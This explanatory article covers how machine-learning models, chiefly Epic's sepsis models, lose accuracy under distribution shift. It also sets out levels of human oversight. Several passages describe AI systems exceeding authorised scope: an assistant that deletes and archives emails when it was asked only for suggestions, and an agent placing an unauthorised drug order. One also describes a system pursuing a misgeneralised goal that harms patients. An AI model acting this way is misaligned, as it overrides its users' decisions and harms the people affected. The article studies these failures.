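# How AI models fail on new data and exceed their intended scope when no human is checking

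## Training data, intended use and human oversight

A machine-learning model is a computer program that developers fit to examples instead of writing its rules themselves. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will deteriorate, and banks use them to spot fraud. Developers fit large language models to enormous amounts of text, and companies connect these models to software tools so that the models can carry out whole tasks. A model usually works well on cases that resemble its examples but may work badly on others, and it generally produces an answer either way. How much a bad answer matters depends on whether a person, such as a doctor, reads it and can disregard it, or a computer carries it out directly.

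One example is a model from Epic Systems, an American vendor of electronic health records, that scores patients for their risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and fast treatment is very important. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's own count of 731 hospitals using the second version of the model in August 2025.

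### From past patients to a score

Dutta and colleagues fitted that second version to patients of their own health system, Mass General Brigham, which runs nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The training data covered about 250,000 adult encounters (visits or stays) from January to May 2023. For each encounter, the data included inputs such as age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication, along with the right answer, or label, which was whether the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition of sepsis.

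The fitting procedure builds many small decision trees, one after another, choosing each new tree to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether the heart rate is above a certain value, and the answers determine an adjustment to the score. Once fitting ends, the trees are fixed. The model then turns any patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, and at Mass General Brigham it did so every 15 minutes.

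This procedure finds combinations of inputs that went together with the sepsis label in those 250,000 encounters, without requiring a theory of what sepsis is. The label depends partly on hospital routine. Wong and colleagues, who used the same definition, point out that it covers only patients for whom clinicians eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it misses septic patients whom nobody treated.

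The training distribution is the range and mix of cases from which the training data was drawn. Here it covers adults at one group of hospitals during five months of 2023, and it reflects those hospitals' laboratories, test-ordering habits and share of very ill patients.

Developers cannot judge a model by its performance on its training data, because a flexible procedure also fits chance patterns in the sample, a problem called overfitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed how large the effect can be, using data on 20,207 trauma patients. They fitted models to samples of 200 to 10,000 patients, deliberately included ten predictors unrelated to survival, and then tested each model on the same sample used to fit it. Their accuracy measure runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. The full dataset gave 0.815,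 while small samples gave anything from 0.7 to just under 1.

The usual remedy is a held-out test, in which developers fit the model to part of the data and measure its performance on the rest. The FDA (2024), which regulates medical devices in the United States, requires separate training and test data for sepsis software. A good result on a held-out test is evidence that the model has learned patterns that extend beyond the patients in the training set.

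Good performance on held-out data from the training source is much weaker evidence that a model's learned patterns hold elsewhere than that they hold within that source. If one hospital's records are randomly split in two, both halves come from the same wards, machines and months. Researchers often describe the two halves as independent, but Collins and colleagues object to that word for this reason.

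Dutta and colleagues tested the model on encounters from March to August 2024, roughly a year after the training period, which is a better test than a random split. But the hospitals and the record system were the same. Expecting similar accuracy in another state, or in the same hospitals after the mix of patients changes, means assuming that the new cases resemble the old ones. A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use, whether in the inputs, in how common the outcome is or in the relationship between inputs and outcome. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* gives the example of a fraud detector trained before the pandemic that might perform poorly afterwards because people's shopping patterns had changed. Collins and colleagues regard variation between places and periods as normal, and conclude that nobody can prove a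 model valid everywhere. For example, the first version of Epic's sepsis model did worse at other hospitals than Epic had reported, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

### What the accuracy figures mean

During the 2024 test, the model's scores went into the record, but clinicians did not see them. Of 198,494 encounters, 5,832 (2.9%) met the Sepsis-3 definition. A hospital has to choose the score that triggers an alert. One threshold that Dutta and colleagues examined was 9, which about 42,000 encounters reached.

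Sensitivity is the share of true cases that reach the threshold. Here it was 82.4%, so the model picked up about 4,800 septic patients and missed about 1,000. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, and it was only 11.4%, because those 4,800 patients sat among 42,000. The two figures look hard to reconcile until one remembers how rare sepsis is. Among patients without sepsis, 19.3% also reached the threshold (the false-positive rate), and there were 33 times as many of them. In general:

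PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If one patient in ten had sepsis and the other two rates were unchanged, the same model would have a PPV of about 32%.

AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold, is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The overall AUROC was 0.89. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, but it does depend on the mix of patients. For sepsis within the next eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is gravely ill and patients with and without sepsis are harder to tell apart. It also depends on how sepsis is defined. Under two other common definitions, the same scores gave an overall AUROC of 0.94 and 0.85.

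Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk to a group of patients, about 20 in every 100 of them have the disease. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the scores rank patients. Halving every score would change every stated risk but leave the AUROC the same. Epic's score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When Dutta and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the estimated calibration error for Sepsis-3 was 0.05, or 5 percentage points. This is larger than the average patient's risk of 2.9%, and they describe the calibration as relatively poor.

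### Intended use and authorised scope

People call a model "out of scope" in two different senses. One concerns its intended use, meaning the inputs, setting and purpose for which its developers built and validated it. The FDA defined intended use unusually clearly when it authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a competing product from Prenosis, in 2024. The software takes up to 22 predetermined inputs from the patient's record. It is for patients in the emergency department or hospital whose clinicians already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Clinicians should not rely on it alone or use it to monitor a patient's response to treatment. The FDA lists failure to generalise adequately to the intended patients among the risks to health, so the software may be inaccurate even when used as labelled.

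European law has a near equivalent. The AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from that purpose but may result from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

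Authorised scope is the set of actions that the person or organisation in charge has permitted a system to take. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, illustrate it with a woman who asks an AI system to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. It returns the list, but it has also already archived several threads and deleted a few emails. She finds that she has lost nothing important. Zhang and colleagues still count this as a breach, because she had asked for suggestions. On their account, the presence or absence of harm does not settle whether a system exceeded its authority. Neither does technical access, since being able to delete files does not give a system permission to delete them.

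A system can go beyond its intended use without going beyond the actions it is authorised to take, and vice versa. Suppose a hospital has a sepsis model fitted only to adults and permits it only to display a score. If staff switch it on in the children's ward, it is outside its intended use, though it still only displays a score. If the model instead runs on the right adults and scores them accurately but also orders antibiotics, its inputs are all within the intended use. The antibiotics may even be the right treatment, but nobody authorised the order. Accuracy tests are designed to find the problem in the children's ward, but they would not reveal the unauthorised order, however many patients they covered.

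### Who acts on the score

Human oversight means that people monitor a system and have the power and time to correct or stop it. Hospitals can run the same sepsis score under very different oversight arrangements. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones, starting with the kind of silent running that Dutta and colleagues used.

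With a human in the loop, the score produces an alert, and no treatment starts until a clinician has reviewed it and decided what to do. With a human on the loop, the system acts first. A high score might trigger a call to a nurse or move the patient up the queue, while staff monitor the system and can step in. In Poursoltan and colleagues' version, the review comes afterwards and may cover only flagged or sampled cases, so staff may find an error too late to correct it. In the automated arrangement, the score triggers the action directly, and people handle only the cases that the system passes to them under rules the hospital set beforehand.

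Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, make finer distinctions, using the example of an AI system that doses drugs. The system may recommend a dose, change the dose while a doctor checks continuously, change it without continuous checking but call for help when its uncertainty is high, or change it with no human backup. In their scheme, the AI takes over the final decision from the human once continuous checking ends. The system then needs some way to recognise cases it cannot handle. They considered the version without backup unrealistic at the time and doubted that it would ever be desirable in medicine.

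By a rough calculation from the Mass General Brigham figures, about 250 encounters a day reached the threshold of 9 during the 168-day test, and in about 220 of them the patient did not have sepsis. If a clinician decides on each alert, those 220 are a heavy burden of interruptions, and a tired clinician may treat some of the patients needlessly. If the software ordered antibiotics and fluids by itself, all 220 patients would get them. A higher threshold would reduce the number, but the PPV never rose above 50%, so at least half of the automatic orders would be mistakes. About six septic patients a day stayed below 9. They would trigger no alert or order under any of the arrangements, and would depend on clinicians noticing them unaided. Poursoltan and colleagues restrict their own example of automated prediction to predefined, low-risk actions, which seems sensible given these numbers. More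 consequential automation has begun elsewhere in medicine, though, and they mention a programme in Utah that allows AI models to refill prescriptions.

### What an AI agent adds

A sepsis model outputs only a number, and someone has to build the connection between that number and a drug order. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a hospital's ordering software, to carry out a task in many steps by itself. An agent asked to handle the morning's sepsis alerts might read the notes, look up laboratory results, message a nurse and draft an order, choosing each step based on the one before.

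Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, contrast this with the older task of overseeing a risk score, where a person had a single output to check. An agent produces a long stream of intermediate actions, often faster than anyone can review them. Agents are also harder to test beforehand. Developers build them to be flexible across many uses without step-by-step instructions, so no tester can list every sequence of actions in advance. With only ten possible actions at each step, a ten-step task allows ten billion sequences. This flexibility also makes both kinds of scope harder to define. An agent for general use has no short list of 22 inputs, and its permissions often come from a sentence its user typed rather than the fixed table of access rights that conventional software would have.

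Three things can then go wrong. A model may give wrong answers on new data, as when a sepsis score fitted to one hospital's patients ranks another hospital's patients badly. A capable system may pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a treatment system's training rewarded higher blood pressure because it went along with recovery in the training cases. With a different group of patients, the system might skilfully raise blood pressure with large volumes of fluid while their kidneys fail. And an agent may take actions that nobody authorised, such as placing an order when the doctor had asked only for a list of patients to see. A clinician who has to approve each step has a chance to stop any of these errors before it reaches a patient. Without that check, all three take effect.

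## Why good test results do not carry over to new data

A little notation makes the gap between a held-out test and real use easier to see. A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A model's risk is its expected loss, meaning the average penalty over all the cases a source could produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write it like this:

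R_P(f) = E_(x,y)~P [loss(f(x), y)]

The model is f, the input is x (say, a patient's record) and the correct label is y (sepsis or no sepsis). P is the probability distribution that produces the cases, and E is the average over P. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the risk is the error rate.

Training approximately minimises R_P, the model's risk (expected loss) under the training distribution P. In use, the model receives cases from another distribution, Q, so the risk that matters is R_Q. A test on held-out data from P gives a good estimate of R_P but does not limit how much R_Q can differ from it.

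Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of emergency patients and 25% of intensive-care patients. At a hospital with 90% emergency and 10% intensive-care patients, its overall error rate is 7%. At a hospital with 40% emergency and 60% intensive-care patients, it is 17%. The overall rate differs because the mix of patients differs, even though the model's error rate for each kind of patient is the same.

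### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Researchers name distribution shifts after the factor that changes. The factors are P(x), how common each input is; P(y | x), how likely each label is for a given input; P(y), how common each label is; and P(x | y), how common each input is among cases with a given label.

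In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same (a "covariate" is an input). The two hospitals above are an example if patients with the same records have the same chance of sepsis at both. Covariate shift does little harm if the model is accurate on the inputs that become more common. It is most dangerous when the new inputs lie outside the range of the training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) points out that, without prior knowledge, there is then no reason to expect the model to be right.

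In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. More people have flu in winter, but a person with flu has much the same symptoms as in summer.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different right answer. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter fitted to one group's email and then given to a new user. If the new user wants a newsletter that the group marked as spam, the filter's old answer is wrong. A hospital causes the same problem when it adopts a new definition of sepsis.

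Label shift also changes P(y | x). For example, a cough is more likely to mean flu in winter, when flu is more common. A known formula relates this change to the base rate, so anyone who knows the new base rate can correct for it. Concept shift has no such formula, and correcting for it usually takes new labelled cases.

Real shifts often combine more than one type, and which factor stays stable may depend on the direction of causation. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports Bernhard Schölkopf's argument that P(y | x) tends to hold steady when the inputs cause the label and to vary when the label causes the inputs. In diagnosis, the label mostly causes the inputs, because diseases cause symptoms.

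### When a disease becomes rarer

Suppose a screening model correctly flags 60% of sick patients (a sensitivity of 0.60) and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones (a specificity of 0.90). Under label shift, prevalence changes but patients within each group look the same as before, so both rates stay fixed. Here is what happens to 10,000 patients when prevalence falls from 7% to 2%.

| | 7% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
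|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 700 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 420 | 120 |
| False alerts | 930 | 980 |
| Positive predictive value | 420 / 1,350 = 31% | 120 / 1,100 = 11% |
| Overall accuracy | 87.9% | 89.4% |

Correct alerts have fallen from nearly one in three to about one in nine. Overall accuracy has still risen, because the model is more accurate on healthy patients than on sick ones, and healthy patients now make up a larger share of the total. The AUROC has not changed. A hospital that tracked only accuracy and AUROC would see no problem, even though its nurses would be handling about eight false alarms for every real case.

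The PPV is lower in the second setting because an alert multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor in both, 0.60 / 0.10 = 6, but the starting odds are much lower in the second. The hospital could restate the probabilities for the new prevalence, but getting back to a PPV of 31% would generally require a higher threshold, which would miss more sick patients.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns from photographs of cows on pasture and camels on sand, and then labels any animal on grass a cow. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A model meant to help doctors make that judgement would see lesions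 before they had marked them, so it could not rely on the ink.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* introduced a simple test case called Coloured MNIST, built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but the designers flip a random quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. They also colour each image red or green according to its label. Say colour predicts the label 90% of the time in training but only 10% in use.

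A model that uses shape is right 75% of the time on both the training source and the new data, while one that uses colour falls from 90% to 10%, far worse than chance. The colour model scores 15 points higher on held-out images from the training source, so a developer who compared the two by test score would pick the one that fails on new data. Combining the features doesn't help. When they disagree in the training data, colour is right three times as often as shape (0.90 × 0.25 against 0.10 × 0.75), so the most accurate model for that data always follows colour, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't change this.

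*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and the standard method gives the wrong answer 90% of the time when the colours are reversed. The original experiment used real images and two training sets, where colour matched the label 80% and 90% of the time. A neural network trained in the standard way scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, where the colours were reversed. A network given only grey images scored 73.5% on the training sets and 73.0% on the test set.

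The paper proposes a training method that penalises reliance on features whose relationship with the label differs between training sets, as colour's does here. The resulting network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the reversed colours. But the method needs training sets in which the shortcut's reliability varies. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, proved for a simplified model that without such variation even unlimited data may not reveal which features are stable. They found that a few very different sources can be more useful than many similar ones. They also constructed cases in which the data contains enough information to identify the stable features but, under an assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can do so.

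Models trained on very large datasets still use some shortcuts, although the greater variety in the data should help. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images. They used 124 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had got wrong and where a misleading feature seemed to be responsible, such as an open umbrella on a sunny day that led the model to answer "rainy". OpenAI's o3 got 29% of these right, compared with 85% of ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, and guessing would have scored 41%. Part of that gap may exist only because questions GPT-4o fails are hard in general. Yang and colleagues therefore also generated new images with and without the misleading feature, and kept only the questions where the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. Further training on such images raised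 one small model's accuracy on unfamiliar shortcuts from 35% to 78%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14%, apparently because some of its success on those had also depended on shortcuts.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's own X-ray machine

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai, and tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. The network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

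Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test. A network could do this easily, because the images contain clues to which hospital they came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

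Within each hospital, where this trick doesn't help, the pneumonia network's AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Its 0.815 in Indiana is no worse. So the drop from 0.931 seems to come largely from an inflated original test score, and less from a loss of skill at reading chest X-rays.

A controlled experiment by Zech and colleagues supports this explanation. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on the combined internal test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 internally and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Making the shortcut more useful in training therefore improved the internal result and worsened the external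 one. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so those figures are imprecise. In the main study, only three of the five comparisons between internal and external performance showed a clear drop.

The same data contains all three kinds of shift. Mount Sinai's patients were older and mostly too ill to travel to the radiology department. The labels differed too, because Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the others. Prevalence also differed greatly. A network trained only at Mount Sinai, with its threshold set to catch 95% of cases, had a PPV of 48% there and 1.4% at NIH. Its specificity also fell, but the lower prevalence alone would have cut the PPV to about 2%.

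### A bound on the error in a new setting

It would be useful to have a guarantee, calculated in advance, of how bad a model could be in a new setting. Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known result of this kind, for models that give yes-or-no answers. They call the training setting the source (S) and the new one the target (T). For any model h from the class of models a developer is choosing among:

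ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) is the target error, the model's error rate in the new setting.
- ε_S(h) is the source error, which a held-out test estimates.
- d(S, T) is the divergence. Take two models from the class and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels.
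- λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single model in the class achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. On target cases, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of divergence, they disagree at most ½ d(S, T) more often on target cases than on source cases. On source cases, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding these together gives the bound.

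The colour example shows how little this bound may guarantee. The colour model's source error is 0.10. Colour and shape disagree on 30% of training images and 70% of images in use, so half the divergence is 0.40. The best joint model uses shape and misclassifies a quarter of the images in each setting, so λ is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The bound is therefore 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.50 = 1.00, which rules nothing out because no error rate can exceed 1. The shape model's bound is even higher, at 1.15, although its error rate is the same in both settings.

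The terms are also hard to measure in practice. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating λ usually requires at least some labelled data from the target, but a hospital with enough labelled data of its own could measure the model's error directly. The divergence is a worst case over every pair of models, which *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) describes as potentially hard to estimate. Ben-David and colleagues give a way to estimate it from samples, but it adds a correction for sampling error that grows with the flexibility of the model class. For a linear model with 100 inputs, and 100,000 unlabelled cases from each setting, the correction alone is about 0.63 at 95% confidence.

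Developers can approximate a simpler form of the divergence by training a model to tell source inputs from target inputs. The easier that is, the larger the divergence. Zech and colleagues' network could tell NIH images from Mount Sinai images almost perfectly, so for networks of that kind the bound allows any error rate. But the AUROC of the network trained at NIH fell only from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The theorem is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting error rates. If λ is large, no model in the class does well in both settings, and no amount of training on source data alone will fix that.

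### Models with equal test scores

In the colour example, the training data favours the wrong feature, but sometimes training data favours neither feature. If shape also predicted the label 90% of the time in training, the colour model and the shape model would get the same test score, and an arbitrary detail of the training run could determine which one the developer got. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training procedure can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data. A similar ambiguity about which goal a system has learned can lead to goal misgeneralisation.

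D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On the ordinary test they scored nearly the same, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did little to predict its score on the pixelated photographs.

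D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in medicine. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, differing only in their random starting point, varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them had almost identical calibration on every familiar camera type but clearly different calibration on the new one. Ten versions of a skin-condition model varied in accuracy on some skin types, though the researchers describe that evidence as exploratory.

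Underspecification needs a different remedy from a shortcut that training rewards. A model that avoids such a shortcut has to give up some accuracy on the ordinary test, as the shape model does. With underspecification, a better model may score just as well on the ordinary test, so that test can't identify it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend looking for it with stress tests, such as separate results for each patient group, data from a different instrument, or pairs of inputs that differ in one detail that shouldn't matter.

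### Accuracy on the line

The strongest evidence that test scores are still informative outside the training distribution comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on held-out data (in-distribution) against its accuracy on data from a different source (out-of-distribution). On many datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line once the axes were rescaled. The line accounted for 98% of the variation between models on satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world, and for more than 99% on several alternative versions of a standard image test.

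The models still lost accuracy on the new data, often a lot, but those that scored higher on the original test usually scored higher on the new data too. Improving the ordinary test score is therefore a reasonable way to improve performance on new data, at least for shifts like these.

Miller and colleagues' finding is consistent with the ResNet-50 experiment because they compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with practically the same score. D'Amour and colleagues' results also follow the overall trend. A larger model scored 86.2% on ImageNet, against ResNet-50's 75.9%, and 52.0% on photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, against ResNet-50's 25.9%. Test scores help predict which model will do better elsewhere when they differ a lot, but may help very little when the difference is small.

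Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. In one, a dataset of breast-cancer tissue images, the out-of-distribution images came from a hospital that was not in the training data and used different staining and imaging procedures. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. For anyone buying a medical model, this exception matters more than the photograph collections in which accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on new data.

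Later work found cases where the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is curved or negative. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a moon-shaped relationship between accuracy on different subgroups when the data contained a shortcut. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found that choosing a model by its in-distribution score can miss the one that performs best out of distribution. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified one set of conditions that reverses the relationship: wrong labels in the training data, a shortcut or many irrelevant features, and a model flexible enough to memorise the wrong labels. In their simplified linear version, more data improved in-distribution accuracy but reduced out-of-distribution accuracy. Their satellite-image experiment used a label-noise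 setting of 0.5, far more than most developers would tolerate, and the positive relationship returned when they removed the noise or stopped training before the models had memorised it.

A more serious challenge comes from Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the straight line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is often a product of averaging over very different cases. They used an algorithm to search standard out-of-distribution test sets and found groups of examples, some larger than half of the test set, on which better in-distribution models did worse. Such a search will find some exceptions by chance, but many of the groups had something recognisable in common. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes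 chest X-ray models whose overall performance improved while they got worse for patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the straight line to test sets that leave out harmful changes in shortcuts. If so, the line holds on those benchmarks partly because they lack the kind of shift that Coloured MNIST was built to show.

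Testing a model on data from a different source before using it is much better than relying on a held-out test alone. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether success on one such outside test predicts success on another. They further trained two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and measured accuracy on seven outside test sets at many points during training. Any two of these scores will tend to rise together because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, they predicted each outside score from the in-distribution score and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. They then checked whether a model that did better than expected on one outside test also did better than expected on another.

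They found no general pattern. Scores on two test sets could be strongly positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent. After training on one dataset, the largest OPT model averaged 96.1% on held-out data and 86.0% on one outside set, but 49.7% on another, where guessing would score 50%. A developer who had tested it only on the first outside set would have had good reason to think it had learned the task. The experiments covered only one language task, used at most 128 training examples, and tested models of up to about 30 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026. Newer systems may be more consistent.

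## How far accuracy falls after deployment

Epic's sepsis model is a good guide to how far accuracy can fall in practice, because hundreds of hospitals use it and several independent teams have tested it.

### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. Epic developed it on data from a small number of hospitals and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled 11 later results from outside hospitals, covering 922,754 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65. At that level, the model gives a non-septic patient a higher score than a septic one about 35% of the time, compared with 17% to 24% by Epic's figures.

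The best-known of these tests came from the University of Michigan in June 2021. Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert threshold the researchers used, it missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It also rarely found cases that staff had not already noticed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic criticised the findings, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

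Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he objects to its use of billing codes to define sepsis, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The fall from Epic's range to 0.63 therefore reflects both new patients and a new definition of sepsis, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

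Wong and colleagues mention another possible cause, version 1's use of antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the order is a good predictor of a sepsis diagnosis but comes too late to be much use as a warning.

Accuracy also varied widely between hospitals around the pooled figure of 0.65. Nine of the 11 results come from a 2023 study of a single hospital network, with more than 800,000 encounters, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 (barely better than guessing) to 0.72. About 12% of patients had sepsis at the two lowest-scoring hospitals, compared with 4% to 5% at the two highest-scoring ones, so the model seems to have helped least where sepsis was most common. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer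 or several conditions at once, perhaps for the same reason that version 2 does worse in intensive care.

Other Epic models have held up better, or at least some of them have. The meta-analysis compared Epic's own AUROC figures with pooled results from outside studies:

| Epic model | Epic's figure | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
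| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model's AUROC barely fell on average, but it ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across sites. About half of the end-of-life model's large apparent drop may come from testing it on a narrower and sicker group than Epic used. Two of its three outside studies covered only cancer patients, and its AUROC in those was 0.71 and 0.73. In the third, which covered adults aged 65 or over, it was 0.82.

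### Version 2 and local fitting

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the regression with the boosted trees described earlier, adopted the Sepsis-3 definition and let each hospital refit the model to its own past patients. Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1 in August 2025.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had refitted it before deploying it. To compare sites fairly, they found the score threshold at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

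| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's tests of version 2 had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were roughly right. But a hospital couldn't have worked out its own result from them. The model ranked patients better at MetroHealth than at the other three sites, but its PPV was lower there than at Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

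The differences in threshold matter even more in practice. Epic recommends a score of 25 as a starting point for evaluation, but that score doesn't mean the same thing in Ann Arbor and Atlanta, even after local fitting. At Michigan, a threshold of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. At the other three systems, it would have caught more than 60%, but with more false alarms than the table implies.

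Version 2 outperformed version 1 at all four systems and at every threshold. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 7% and 14%. Much of the loss that hospitals saw with version 1 was therefore avoidable. It is hard to tell which change caused the improvement, because Epic altered the algorithm, the definition and the fitting together. The test also used the Sepsis-3 definition, which version 2 was trained to predict and version 1 was not. Every site had refitted the model, so Wong and colleagues could not determine how version 2 performs without refitting.

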